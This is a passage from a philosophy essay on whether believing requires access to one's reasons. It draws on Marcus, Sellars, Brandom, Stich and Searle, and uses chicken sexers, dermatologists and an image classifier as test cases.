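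Marcus also offers a theory of belief to explain this result. He says that to believe something is to view it as what one ought to believe. For example, a poker player might wonder whether her opponent is bluffing, and conclude that he is when he eagerly offers to show her his hand if she folds. It would make no sense to tell her that this explains why she thinks she *ought* to believe he is bluffing, and then ask why she actually believes it, because in ordinary deliberation these are not separate steps. So when she says "I believe he's bluffing", she is expressing her view of his hand, which requires no evidence about herself.

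The first premise is the weak point, because a dog cannot assert anything. Marcus replies that a believer must be able to understand a request for her reasons, and that a creature without language cannot. But this is very close to what the argument needs to prove. He says that his topic is the state we attribute to normal adults, and he does not assume that animals believe in the same sense. That is a fair way to study adult belief, but like Boyle's claims about mature human beings, it settles nothing about other creatures. Moore's paradox doesn't either, because it arises only for someone who can say or think "I believe".

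### Does every belief need another belief about it?

Suppose that to believe the subway is safe, I must know that I believe it. Knowing something usually involves believing it, so I would need a second belief, that I believe the subway is safe. By the same rule, I would have to know that I have this second belief, which would require a third, and so on without end, but nobody has infinitely many beliefs about the subway. Step 2 of the original argument has the same problem if "seeing *p* as its own view" means having a further belief about one's belief.

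Marcus replies that believing something and knowing that one believes it are a single exercise of a single capacity, not two states. He considers what it would mean to know that I know that I believe the subway is safe, and finds that the extra words add nothing. He gives a similar reply to a regress that threatens his theory of belief. The regress would arise if believing *p* were believing that one ought to believe *p*, because that belief would need another, and so on. Marcus answers that "what one ought to believe" describes the attitude, not its content. Similarly, someone who doubts a rumor can regard it as doubtful without forming a separate belief that it is doubtful.

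This stops the regress, but it makes the self-knowledge harder to understand. Marcus says that "I believe the subway is safe", in ordinary use, expresses a view of the subway rather than an assertion about the speaker. The woman on the dating site, however, acts on a fact about herself. If her knowledge of that fact is of the ordinary kind, the regress may return. If it is not, we need to explain how it can give her a reason to sign up. In *Replies to Leite, Shaw, and Campbell*, Marcus concedes that the idea is difficult to make out.

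A more modest reply draws on Roessler's suggestion that a rational person's beliefs are *potentially reflective*. Such a person can say what she believes when the question comes up, because this ability is part of having mastered judgment. An unlimited ability is not a problem, since a child who has learned to count can always add one without having infinitely many numbers in her head. Potential reflection is enough for the ownership condition, which requires only an ability.

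### Beliefs that people hide from themselves

Self-deception and unconscious belief look like counterexamples to the claim that we know what we believe. In an example from Marcus, William is an unsuccessful painter whose brother Alfred is famous. When Alfred disappears and people start hunting for him, galleries take an interest in William. William believes the galleries only want to find Alfred. But he tells his friends that the art world has finally recognized his talent, and he flies into a rage if they doubt it.

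One could deny that William believes the unpleasant truth, but Marcus thinks that he believes it, knows that he does, and keeps both the belief and the knowledge out of his mind. Marcus argues that William must be aware of his belief because he is clearly disturbed, and a burglar can't disturb you if you are not aware of him. I don't think the comparison supports this conclusion. William is presumably upset that nobody wants his paintings, and he is aware of that simply by believing it. The burglar corresponds to the lack of interest in his work, which can upset William even if he doesn't notice his belief about it.

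Shaw (2024), in *Marcus on self‐conscious knowledge of belief*, argues that we may say self-deceived people knew the truth all along on some level, but we would not say they knew all along that they knew it. He also doubts the argument's premises and objects to the step from being able to act on a fact to knowing it. I cannot intentionally ride a particular bike unless I am aware of it, but I don't lose the ability to ride it when I forget that it is there.

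In his replies, Marcus gives the example of a button that makes it rain. Someone who wants rain but doesn't know what the button does can still press it. She can't press it *because* it will make it rain, since that fact plays no part in her thinking. This seems right, and it shows that the ability to act on a fact differs from the ability to ride a bike. It doesn't show whether William has the first ability with regard to his belief. Marcus says that William has it and that something blocks it. Shaw can say that William will have it once he stops deceiving himself, and William's behavior doesn't obviously show which of them is right.

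Marcus has a better example. A man keeps finishing his brother's sentences to undermine him, but when asked about it, he says, without exactly lying, that he is trying to help. If undermining his brother is his aim, and not just an effect of what he does, then in some sense he must know that it is. So people can apparently hide from themselves something they know. But it doesn't follow that they know about every belief they hide.

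The philosopher Adam Leite, drawing on clinical practice, distinguishes patients who say they always half knew they had a certain belief from those who are astonished to find they have it. Marcus accepts the distinction and says his thesis covers only the first group. He classes the second with people who have an implicit bias, whose thinking follows a pattern they never endorsed. Leite also describes a patient who admits to believing that she is unlovable while recognizing that her husband loves her for who she is. What she says comes close to a Moorean sentence, but she means it, reporting her belief as a biographer might.

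Marcus can keep his thesis by setting such cases aside, but this narrows it. The astonished patient says, "I do believe that", and Marcus agrees that she is using the word properly. If so, there is a good sense of "belief" in which people sometimes fail to know what they believe. *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority* (McCullagh 2002) makes a similar complaint, that Davidson's and Burge's accounts of self-knowledge leave no room for failures we attribute to one another. It recommends an account that allows for these failures while preserving our special authority about our own minds. An ownership condition on these lines would require believers to be able to recognize *most* of their beliefs as their own.

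### Whether animals believe in a different sense

Marcus's more recent *'Belief' and Belief* gives a fuller account of what animals have. Marcus argues there that the word "belief" has several related senses, as "healthy" does when we apply it to a person, a meal and an appetite. Someone who says "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" uses "believe" to express doubt. When we say that a woman drove across town because she believed a butcher had good lamb, we may mean that she was completely certain but wrong. Marcus thinks the word also has a different sense when we apply it to dogs than when we apply it to people.

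Marcus's argument for this starts from doubtful belief. A person may stay back from the edge of a cliff because of an irrational fear of falling, or because she thinks her evidence that the fence will hold is weak. He says we can't draw this distinction for a dog that won't fetch its bone from a yard guarded by a rottweiler, because a dog has no view about its evidence. Only a creature that can examine its own beliefs can believe something while recognizing that it may be false. He infers that our confident beliefs also draw on this capacity, since a doubtful belief is an ordinary belief with a doubt added.

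The inference is not convincing. People can add a doubt to a belief, which shows that they can think about their beliefs, but not that having beliefs requires this ability.

The argument draws on a general view of how people differ from other animals. Boyle and Marcus hold a *transformative* view, on which becoming rational changes the capacities that an animal already had. Boyle contrasts this with an additive view, on which people have the same kind of beliefs as dogs and can also reflect on them. Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, describes the transformative significance of reason as the central concern of a volume of essays on John McDowell, whose philosophy led to much of this work. On the transformative view, a dog's belief and ours differ in kind because we understand that a false belief is a mistake and hold ourselves to that standard. A dog's false belief is also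 defective, but the dog does not apply the standard.

Marcus illustrates this with a toy rat that has a real rat's tail glued to it. The toy does not have a tail in the sense that a living rat does, because the tail is not a working part of an animal. Likewise, he says, no similarity between the brain processes of dogs and people can settle whether their beliefs are of the same kind. But the comparison is unfair, because a glued-on tail does nothing for the toy, whereas a dog's belief that its owner is home sends it to the door. A cat's tail might be a better comparison, since cats plainly have tails even though they use them differently from rats.

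Even if the transformative view is true, the conclusion of the five-step argument does not follow from it. Marcus treats human and animal belief as two kinds of the same thing. In both, roughly, the believer is wrong if the content is false and is bound to act as if it were true. A system that could not see a content as its own view would lack the human kind of belief but might still have another kind. Marcus adds that the theory does not specify which creatures are rational. Anyone who uses the theory to show that a system believes nothing has changed the sense of "believe" between step 2 and the conclusion.

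### Where reflection comes in

Boyle himself no longer requires much self-awareness of a believer. In his 2024 book *Transparency and Reflection*, he argues that self-awareness in its basic form is implicit. A person who is thinking about the world is aware of her own state of mind through the way the world appears to her, and she can make this awareness explicit by reflecting. As Roessler explains, Boyle doesn't think the implicit kind requires the concept of belief. A child who considers whether there is a biscuit in the tin may answer the question, and treat it as closed, without thinking about her own opinion.

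Roessler has two doubts about this. Boyle insisted that people do not work out what they believe from a prior basis, since that would make them their own biographers. Yet if the child lacks the concept of belief, her implicit awareness cannot amount to knowing *that* she believes something. Her awareness then looks like a basis from which she will later acquire that knowledge, which is what Boyle wanted to avoid.

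His other doubt concerns what it takes to think well about a question. When the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, a competent thinker should withhold judgment. Roessler argues that she needs the thought "I don't know" to do this, and that no thought purely about the world would do as well. "There is no evidence", for example, might be false, since there may be plenty that she hasn't seen. Many two-year-olds already use "I don't know" appropriately, so he doubts that children first learn to reason and only later learn to reflect. He thinks they acquire both abilities gradually.

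This is a good account of how people become competent thinkers, but holding back comes in degrees too. A child who has looked in one cupboard and goes on to the next has not settled where the biscuits are, and she may do this without thinking about her own ignorance. Roessler's argument is about *full* mastery, and he allows that young children have beliefs in the sense in which toddlers can walk. That is compatible with a creature having beliefs with only partial mastery.

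One kind of belief may require reflection. Ziff, in *How to make up your mind*, uses the term "committed beliefs" for beliefs we commit ourselves to through reflection and conscious reasoning. The young doctor's diagnosis might be one, if she reached it by going through the checklist, but her belief that the floor will hold her weight probably isn't. The case for the ownership condition is strongest for committed beliefs, and we have seen no good argument that extends it to every creature that has beliefs.

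### "No reason" as an answer to "why?"

If we restrict the account to people, it still need not imply that they know what their beliefs rest on. "Why do you think so?" is always in order, but Hieronymi's definition refers to the reasons "if any", which allows that there may be none. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work on intentional action Hieronymi follows, had pointed out that someone who is asked why they are doing something and answers "for no particular reason" has not rejected the question. Similarly, if you ask how much money I have in my pocket, "none" is a good answer. To reject the question, I would have to say something like "I don't have a pocket."

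The same is true of belief. Marcus describes someone who is frightened of standing by a floor-to-ceiling window. Asked for her evidence that she will fall, she would reply that she doesn't think she will. The question doesn't apply to her, because her fear is not her view of what will happen. The senior doctor, by contrast, accepts that the question applies to her. If a student asks why the mole is malignant, she may say, "I can't tell you, but it is," admitting that she has little to offer. This is still an answer, and the belief is still hers, although Marcus says that such answers are weak and leave the speaker as vulnerable as possible to contrary evidence.

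Marcus also makes the stronger claim that a person who believes something *for* a reason must know what that reason is. He argues that it would be absurd to announce that there are cameras everywhere, so the subway is safe, and then deny that the cameras are one's reason for thinking so. People do misreport their reasons, which is a difficulty for this view. His claim implies that whatever the senior doctor's eye picked up in the mole was not her reason for the diagnosis, unless she knows what it was and something prevents her from bringing it to mind. That exception is hard to accept if she was never aware of the feature. So Marcus should probably say that the feature caused her belief and that she holds it for no reason, or only for the reason that she can tell a melanoma by looking. This sounds harsh, given how good she is at spotting melanomas, but he does not say that she lacks the belief.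 He holds explicitly that one can regard a claim as worthy of belief without having any reasons for it.

The most demanding of these philosophers requires a believer to be ready to treat the question "why?" as applying to herself, but even he does not require access to the belief's original grounds. This supports step 3 if the step means that a believer must be able to consider reasons. It does not support the idea that she must be able to report the reasons that led to her belief.

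A person can also consider a reason without giving in to it. Marcus imagines a man whom the CIA shows overwhelming evidence that his wife is a Russian spy. The man understands what the evidence supports and admits that he ought to believe it, but he can't. Similarly, the senior doctor could hear that the mole has looked the same since childhood, grant that this counts against her diagnosis, and still stand by it. Marcus thinks that only a speaker can do such things, because responding to a request for reasons requires understanding it. That is plausible when one person asks another, but less obvious when someone alone in her kitchen is about to search her coat for her keys, remembers hearing them drop onto the table, and looks there instead.

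## Giving and asking for reasons

The woman searching for her keys doesn't have to give anyone her reasons, but she learned to weigh reasons by talking with other people. As a child she said things, adults asked her how she knew, and she found out which answers they would accept. Some philosophers think this kind of exchange makes belief possible. On their social version of the grounds condition, a believer must be able to take part in a practice in which people make claims, ask each other for reasons, and hold each other to what they have said.

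### What an observer has to know

The idea goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and his long 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He asks what it takes for someone who says "This is green" to express something she knows by looking. One answer is that she tends to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in normal conditions. This is close to what H. H. Price called the "thermometer view". A thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings, and we can read the temperature from it, but it doesn't know how warm it is.

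In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Robert Brandom makes the same point with a parrot that squawks "That's red" exactly when a human observer would. He allows that the two have something important in common, since both respond differently to red things than to other things, but he holds that only the human observer knows that the thing is red.

Sellars sets two requirements for a person's report "This is green" to express knowledge. First, the report must have authority, which means that others can infer from it that something green is there. A parrot that reliably squawks at red things makes reports with this kind of authority. Second, the person must recognize the authority of her report, so she must know that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions. A shopper shows this sort of knowledge when she distrusts a store's lighting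 and carries a shirt to the window before saying what color it is. So nobody can know even one fact by observation without knowing a good deal else. Sellars concludes that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, as well as describing it.

Sellars places knowledge in the "space of reasons", where a speaker must be able to justify what she says. He remarks that an assertion with no connection to its authority "may express conviction", though not knowledge. So a shopper who could not say why her eyesight should be trusted might still believe that the shirt is green, and showing that a system cannot justify its claims is not enough to show that it has no beliefs.

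What Sellars calls psychological nominalism could link belief to the ability to defend one's claims. This is the thesis that all awareness of facts, or of a thing as belonging to a sort, is "a linguistic affair". On this view, a baby may have sensations of red, but she cannot notice that something is red until she has the concept, which she gets by learning to use words. If belief requires this kind of awareness, speechless creatures have no beliefs. But it is not obvious that having a language brings the ability to defend one's claims. Sellars strengthens the connection by arguing that nobody understands even "red" without a lot of general knowledge, but a speaker could have that knowledge and still be hopeless at defending what she says.

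### Keeping score on one another

Brandom tries to connect belief itself to reasons. He describes conversation as a game in which the players keep score on each other. He developed this account at length in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and applies it more briefly in a later chapter, *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*.

A player who makes a claim takes on a *commitment* to it and to what follows from it. Someone who says a scarf is red is also committed to its being colored. She has an *entitlement* to the claim if she has a right to it, which she can show by making another claim that supports it (the scarf is scarlet) or by referring the question to the person who told her. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "it's red all over" and "it's green all over". Other players can *challenge* a claim, for instance by making an incompatible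 one, and the speaker then has to defend her claim or *withdraw* it. Until something counts against the claim, other players normally treat her as entitled to it and may repeat it on her word.

*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey 2002) uses the example of marsh tits and willow tits, which look almost identical, though only the willow tit has a distinct patch on its wing. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carol all know this and are watching a small brown bird on a fence. Carol keeps the following score for Ana.

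| Move | Ana's commitments | Her entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says that the bird is a marsh tit. | It is a marsh tit, so it is a bird, has no wing patch, and is not a willow tit. | Yes, by default. Carol may pass the claim on. |
| Ben says that he can see a pale patch on its wing. | The same. | In doubt. Ben's claim is incompatible with hers, and Carol trusts them equally. |
| Ana answers that the sun is on its feathers. | The same, and that Ben saw a reflection. | Restored for now, because her answer explains what Ben saw. |
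| The bird hops into the shade, and Ben says that the patch is still there. | The same. | Lost. She has no answer, but she has not taken her claim back. |
| Ana withdraws her claim and says that it is a willow tit. | It is a willow tit, so it is a bird and is not a marsh tit. | Yes. The patch supports the new claim. |

After Ben's second remark, Ana is still committed to a claim she is no longer entitled to, so Carol has to keep track of both commitments and entitlements. No one keeps an official score, and Carol would have scored the exchange differently if she had been closer to the fence and had seen a plain wing. When Carol says that Ana *knows* something, she attributes a commitment and an entitlement to Ana and takes on the same commitment herself. Carol might have said at the start that Ana knew it was a marsh tit, but by the end she would say that Ana only thought so.

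Ana regains a lost entitlement in the middle of the exchange, as people often do. Schaefer (2016) argues that the kinds of inference on which Brandom builds his theory make this impossible, and suggests a modification that would allow it. If the argument is right, the theory needs changing.

A more serious problem for the grounds condition is that commitments are not quite beliefs. A liar takes on the same commitments as an honest speaker, and his listeners are right to hold him to them, but he doesn't believe what he says. Ana is committed to everything that follows from her claim, including consequences she has never thought of. A defender of the account could count as beliefs only the commitments that a person acknowledges and acts on. A liar who says a bridge is safe but takes the ferry himself would then not count as believing his claim. This seems right, but it makes belief depend on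 the role a claim plays in a person's own thinking and action, and the public score becomes evidence of what she believes.

### The chicken sexer's reasons

Commercial hatcheries employ people to sort newly hatched chicks into males and females. In Brandom's telling, these chicken sexers are reliable but have no idea how they do it. He also reports hearing that they think they go by sight, but that research has shown they go by smell. If this were true, a sexer who tried to explain why they judged a particular chick to be male would give the wrong explanation.

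Brandom points out that the chicken sexer would normally still have a good reason for his belief. He is inclined to call this chick male, and he is nearly always right about such things, so the chick is probably male. He did not reach his verdict by this inference, but he can offer it to anyone who asks. The inference is also more than an afterthought, because he would presumably stop trusting his verdicts if he learned that half the chicks he called male last month were female. He also understands what he is claiming, since he knows that a male chick will not become a hen and that the egg farm won't want it. A parrot that squawked "male" at the same chicks could not cite its record, and its squawk would not commit it to anything about eggs.

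Brandom needs someone who is reliable but doesn't think so for his example of a belief with no reason behind it. He imagines an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking at them. She distrusts these impressions and always runs microscopic and chemical tests before she reports a result. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her impressions are usually right. When the tests confirm one of them, the colleagues can reasonably say she already knew. Brandom agrees, and he accepts the main insight of *reliabilism*, that a true belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot justify it.

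Here Brandom asks less than Sellars, who thought that the observer must recognize her own authority. For Brandom, it can be enough that somebody else recognizes it. John McDowell, another philosopher influenced by Sellars, has criticized Brandom's account of observation. Čukljević (2021), in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*, separates McDowell's objections about meaning from those about knowledge, and argues that those about knowledge face serious difficulty.

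A trainee chick sexer who has learned to tell males from females without realizing it is in the same position as the pottery expert. Brandom grants that it would be irresponsible for the trainee to believe that a chick is male, when he could just put it in the bin marked "M" and wait to hear whether he was right, but writes that "cognitively irresponsible beliefs can genuinely be beliefs". He says that denying this builds the demand for reasons into the definition of "belief", which begs the question against the reliabilist.

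Brandom, who did most to develop the social account, denies that a person must be able to give a reason for each thing she believes, which matters a great deal for the five-step argument. He thinks only that beliefs she cannot give a reason for must be exceptions. In a community where nobody could ever give a reason, he argues, people could not regard each other as reliable, because to regard someone as reliable is to be ready to draw conclusions from what he says, and that already supplies a reason. They would be like measuring instruments that nobody reads. Brandom admits that this argument falls short of a proof.

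He puts more weight on the claim that a state is a belief only if it can be a reason for other states and other states can be reasons for it. Iron reliably rusts in damp air and a land mine reliably explodes under a certain weight, but neither response involves reasons. The same is true of the parrot's response, since the parrot does not rule out green when it squawks "That's red".

### How real chick sexers do it

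The story that chick sexers rely on smell appears to be false. Biederman and Shiffrar's *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987) began with Heimer Carlson, a Californian who had sexed 55 million chicks over fifty years. He opened the chick's vent with his fingers and, under a bright lamp, spent about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. It is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson could circle the important area in pictures, and he agreed with the researchers' sketches of the contrast. Some sexers described the males as "round" and the females as "pointy".

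Biederman and Shiffrar then tested people with no experience of chicks on 18 pictures, which included many rare and difficult types. Half the people then spent about a minute reading a sheet that described where to look and what shape to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while the others, who retook the test without the sheet, did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals scored only 72%, although the job requires 98% or more. The researchers suspect that the professionals were hampered by not being able to handle the bird, since gentle pressure changes the shape of the bead.

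The mistakes are better evidence of what sexers rely on than the scores are. Once the novices had read the sheet, they tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. All five professionals mistook one female for a male in a picture where the camera angle made her bead look convex. So the shape of the bead probably determines much of what sexers say, and they know they are looking at it. The professionals never misjudged the most common types, even though they couldn't smell the chicks in the pictures.

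Horsey reports that professional chicken sexers often say they have no idea how they decide, and quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." He argues that they pick up on specific features without being aware of it, as readers do with letters. In one experiment, people who had to say whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows", which suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing. He adds that most of us couldn't say how we recognize a chair or a tiger. The sexers' accuracy seems no more puzzling than ordinary recognition, though *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (Pacific Standard, 2018) still calls it "a riddle".

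Horsey thinks teachers have to point out the relevant features first, since people kept chickens for thousands of years without discovering those features. The chick sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed did not remember seeing any diagrams of the bead. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked the results.

Professional chick sexers knew how accurate they were. Hatcheries kept careful records because pay depended on them. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each chick sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone who was right less than about 97% of the time would have lost money. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked. So real sexers can cite their records, as Brandom supposed, and can often say something about the chick as well. His example of a reliable believer with no reasons fits a trainee in the first weeks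 better than it fits an experienced sexer.

### Where the reasons stop

If every claim needs a reason, and every reason is itself a claim, then each reason needs another. Philosophers call this the *regress of justification*. A child who keeps asking "why?" soon exhausts her parents' answers. If believing something required being able to give every reason in the series, nobody would believe anything.

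Brandom's scoring avoids this because a speaker can be entitled to a claim without first defending it. Ana was entitled to her claim until Ben said something that counted against it. A challenge also needs some entitlement, so if a stranger with no reason for doubt had asked Ana how she knew that it was a bird at all, the score would not have changed. Similarly, a person who has forgotten where she learned that tigers are native to Asia may keep saying so until someone gives her reason to doubt it.

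Default entitlement, which lets a claim stand until someone challenges it, can look too generous. In a village where everyone trusts the astrologer, nobody challenges his forecasts, so the villagers all treat him as entitled to them. But a visitor can judge his entitlement for herself and ask about last year's forecasts. Default entitlement sets a claim's initial status, and it would be a poor test of whether the claim is justified in the end. It works better in an account of belief, since we want to allow that the villagers believe the astrologer.

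Sellars faces a regress of his own. He says that to know by looking that something is green, Jones must know that his reports of green are reliable. Presumably Jones learned this from earlier cases in which he said "green" and the thing was green. But to know about those cases, it seems he must already have known that his reports were reliable. Sellars replies that Jones only has to know about the earlier cases *now*. As a small child he said "green" in front of green things without knowing that they were green or that his reports were reliable, and today he remembers those occasions and can use them as evidence.

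A person can come to know about a past event later. Someone might remember a caller in an unfamiliar uniform, learn years afterwards what the uniform meant, and realize that the caller was a bailiff. But she knew at the time that she was looking at a man in a uniform. Sellars needs a child who knew nothing by observation, yet stored something he could later remember as a fact about green things. It would be natural to say that the child had some beliefs about what he saw before he could vouch for them. That would be consistent with Sellars's account of knowledge, but it would count against applying the same requirement to belief.

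The rest of Sellars's view is easier to accept. He says that empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself, and that it can call any claim into question, "though not all at once". On this view, someone can believe rationally without having a reason ready, as long as she would take a real challenge seriously.

### Thinkers with nobody to answer to

A castaway is no great problem for the social account, because she learned to talk before the shipwreck and can keep score of her own commitments. If she decides that the stream is safe to drink from and then falls ill, she can withdraw the claim. Infants and animals are harder cases because they have never taken part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

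Brandom imagines a community in which children first learn to sort lollipops into piles labeled with color words. Once adults have found a child reliable, she begins to form beliefs, such as that a lollipop is purple, and by then she can give a reason, even if only that she can tell by looking. The example succeeds in showing that people could have reasons for everything they believe, but it is a strange description of real children. A toddler who likes the purple ones and digs through the bag for another seems to have some view about what is in her hand before any adult has found her reliable.

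Sellars would warn us against assuming that a child who cannot yet talk is already dimly aware of all the things she will later learn to name. The warning is reasonable, since we should not assume that she sorts the world as we do, but it doesn't follow that she has no beliefs about it.

The comparison with the parrot also fails to show that inference requires giving and asking for reasons. The parrot's squawk fell short because nothing followed from it and nothing counted against it. Suppose a monkey sees a leopard climb a tree along its usual route to some figs. The monkey takes a longer route, then returns to the usual one after it sees the leopard leave. It combines what it registered about the leopard with what it knows about the figs, and revises the first when it gets new information, without another monkey asking for a reason. If this is enough for a state to serve as a premise, then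 creatures can draw inferences without giving or asking for reasons.

Someone who accepts Brandom's account would probably answer that the monkey's states only cause its behavior. For a premise to *support* a conclusion, there must be a difference between the conclusions a creature draws and the ones it should draw. On this account, speakers create that difference by keeping score of one another's commitments. This is a good account of being answerable to other people. But a monkey that keeps avoiding the tree long after the leopard has gone is making a mistake about the tree, whether or not anyone is watching. Davidson's appeal to a second creature ran into much the same difficulty.

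People learn to reason by talking to each other, but it doesn't follow that every animal must, just as ducks can swim without being taught. Brandom writes that he knows of no plausible alternative to his way of distinguishing beliefs from the responses of parrots and land mines. The monkey example suggests one that keeps his requirement that beliefs work together as premises and conclusions but drops the requirement that anyone be able to ask about them.

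## Whether a state with no accessible grounds can be about anything

Someone who denies that the monkey believes there is a leopard in the tree still has to decide whether anything in its head is about the leopard. The same question comes up for the image classifier that labels the mole malignant. We might conclude that its output is not a belief, or, more strongly, that the output has no content of its own and means something only to the people who read it. The output would then be like a printed pathology report, whose ink means that the mole is malignant only because people use words in a certain way.

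Even if the five-step argument is sound, it supports only the conclusion that a state with no accessible grounds is not a belief. People who say that a machine "only produces outputs" can easily slide from there to the stronger conclusion that the state has no content. To reach that conclusion, we would have to add that nothing has content unless it is a belief or gets its content from beliefs. A medical student's supposition that a mole is malignant has content without being a belief, but states that nobody can think about are a better test of this premise, because the student has many beliefs and can think about what she is supposing.

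### States that help to produce beliefs

The psychologist Béla Julesz showed people a random pattern of black and white dots, one copy to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when he moved a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch seemed to float in front of the other dots or lie behind them. People could not say why. Their visual systems must have registered the small difference between the copies, but nobody is aware of measuring it.

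Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls states like this *subdoxastic*, roughly "below belief". They help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He gives another example, from grammar. English speakers can tell at once that a new sentence is ungrammatical, probably because their minds store information about the rules of English, but they cannot state most of those rules.

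Each example also involves an ordinary belief. A woman in Julesz's experiment believes that the patch looks closer than the rest. She can report this belief but cannot give any grounds for it, and Stich never doubts that it is a belief. He is concerned with whether people have access to *what* they believe, not why they believe it. His examples therefore count against any version of the argument that requires believers to report their grounds.

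The state in her visual system also has content. It might represent, for instance, that a certain dot falls slightly nearer the nose on one retina than on the other. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that such states are beliefs, because the mind uses them as premises. But he had trouble saying what the person believes, since most people know nothing about their retinas, and he suggested that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich replies that the difficulty disappears if we stop calling these states beliefs, because we can then say what a state represents without implying that the person believes it.

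On Stich's account, a state represents *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in its usual causes, in the inferences it enters into or in its other effects. The resemblance can be partial, and how much we require depends on our purposes. The classifier's internal state has roughly the same usual cause as the young dermatologist's belief, so we can say that it represents the mole as malignant while denying that it is a belief. But the people in Julesz's experiment have beliefs, and someone could hold that their visual states have content only because they serve a believer, whereas the classifier has no beliefs. Stich's examples show that a state can have content without being a belief, but they leave open whether a system with no beliefs can have states with content.

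### Access or inference?

Adults can normally say what they believe when asked. They can also use their beliefs as premises in reasoning about almost anything, so Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous". Suppose a linguist believes that English has a certain rule, and that if it does, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She will probably conclude that he is. An ordinary speaker whose brain uses the rule, and who has heard that it would refute Chomsky, won't draw that conclusion. The information about the rule helps him understand sentences, but he can't combine it with what he believes about Chomsky.

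Subdoxastic states usually lack both features, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The psychologist E. H. Hess provided a case in which the two partly separate. He showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally could not name any difference. If he had asked them about the pupils, some would probably have noticed. They had access to the information to that extent, but it is still odd to say they believed all along that the pupils were larger. Asking about the pupils seems to produce a new belief, unlike asking a woman for her mother's maiden name, which brings back a belief she already had.

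Stich thinks we hesitate because the earlier state was cut off from the men's other beliefs. A man who had noticed that the girl's earlobes were also larger in that photograph would not have concluded that someone had enlarged several of her features. So in this example the lack of inference seems to matter more than the lack of access.

A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers the opposite case, in which a person is disposed to judge consciously that English has a certain rule. She believes that if it does, Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that he is. It seems natural to say that she believes English has the rule and is just slow to draw the conclusion. But this example removes only one inference. If she also drew no other conclusions from the rule, was not surprised by sentences that broke it, and never relied on it when correcting a student's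 essay, we would begin to suspect that she was just reciting it.

Nobody's beliefs are perfectly connected by inference. A man may know that banks close on public holidays and that Monday is a public holiday, and still walk to the bank on Monday. Marley-Payne argues that the beliefs we can put into words are less well connected than perfect inference would require, and that states we cannot put into words are better connected than philosophers have supposed. There is probably no exact amount of inference at which a state becomes a belief.

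Stich ends by asking why access and inference tend to go together, and says he has only a hunch that it is no accident. Transparency, the idea that people answer "do you believe *p*?" by considering whether *p*, may explain why. If the idea is right, a state that can serve as a premise for almost any question can also serve as a premise for that one. Access would then result from a state's inferential connections, in creatures that can ask themselves questions, rather than being a further requirement on belief.

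The classifier's state leads only to a number on a screen. It does not combine with information about the patient's age, or with the fact that the laboratory is closed until Monday. This is a better reason to deny that the classifier has a belief than its inability to explain its output. The senior dermatologist can't explain her diagnosis either, yet it affects nearly everything she does for the patient that afternoon.

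### Searle's connection principle

Some philosophers would say that the classifier's state has no content. John Searle thought so even about subdoxastic states in people. His argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way, which he calls the *aspectual shape* of the mental state. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. His behavior does not reveal the aspectual shape of his desire, because anything he does to get water is also something he does to get H2O. Searle holds that no description of the man's neurons captures it either.

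A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and this belief has an aspectual shape, even though there is nothing in his head except neurons at work. Searle explains this by saying that the man's brain can cause a conscious thought with the right shape, just as a bottle on a shelf can contain poison when it is not poisoning anyone. He concludes that every unconscious mental state with content must be one that could become conscious, although repression or brain damage may prevent it from doing so. He calls this the *connection principle*.

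If Searle is right, and nobody could ever be conscious of the difference between the two retinal images, then the state Julesz studied is not about anything. The visual system only works *as if* it were measuring that difference. We could also describe water running downhill as looking for the easiest route, and Searle warns that if we took such descriptions literally, everything would have a mind.

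The principle concerns what a person could consciously think, not their grounds for thinking it. The senior doctor is conscious of thinking that the mole is malignant, so her diagnosis has content, whatever led her to it.

The weakest step in Searle's argument is his claim that even with a perfect science of the brain, we would have to *infer* from a man's neurons that he wanted water. Even if this is true, it does not follow that the neurons leave open what he wants. We also have to infer from the structure of a liquid's molecules that it will boil at a low temperature, and that does not show that the molecules leave its boiling point open.

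Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, ask what it means to say that a state "could" become conscious. They imagine a pill that makes people aware of all the processes by which they understand language. If a state counts as potentially conscious because such a pill is possible, then the principle may allow everything that linguists want to say about unconscious rules. A stricter version would require that the very same state could have been conscious. But a state may change too much in becoming conscious to count as the same state. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter or number of syllables, so something in your mind represents the word. Once the word comes to you, you can say it and use it, but the state that lets you do this may not be the one that was there before.

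These objections give less support to the view that the classifier's state has content. Fodor and Lepore point out that the unconscious states in psychological theories belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. They find it plausible that something that could never be conscious would have no states with content, though they add that Searle has not explained why. The classifier is such a thing if we assume it can never be conscious. Searle argues that nothing could settle whether an unconscious robot was looking for water or for H2O. He could likewise ask what makes the classifier's verdict mean that the mole is malignant, and not that the photograph resembles those its trainers labeled "malignant". Anyone who thinks the classifier's state has content of its own needs to answer this question.

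### Contents that people give themselves

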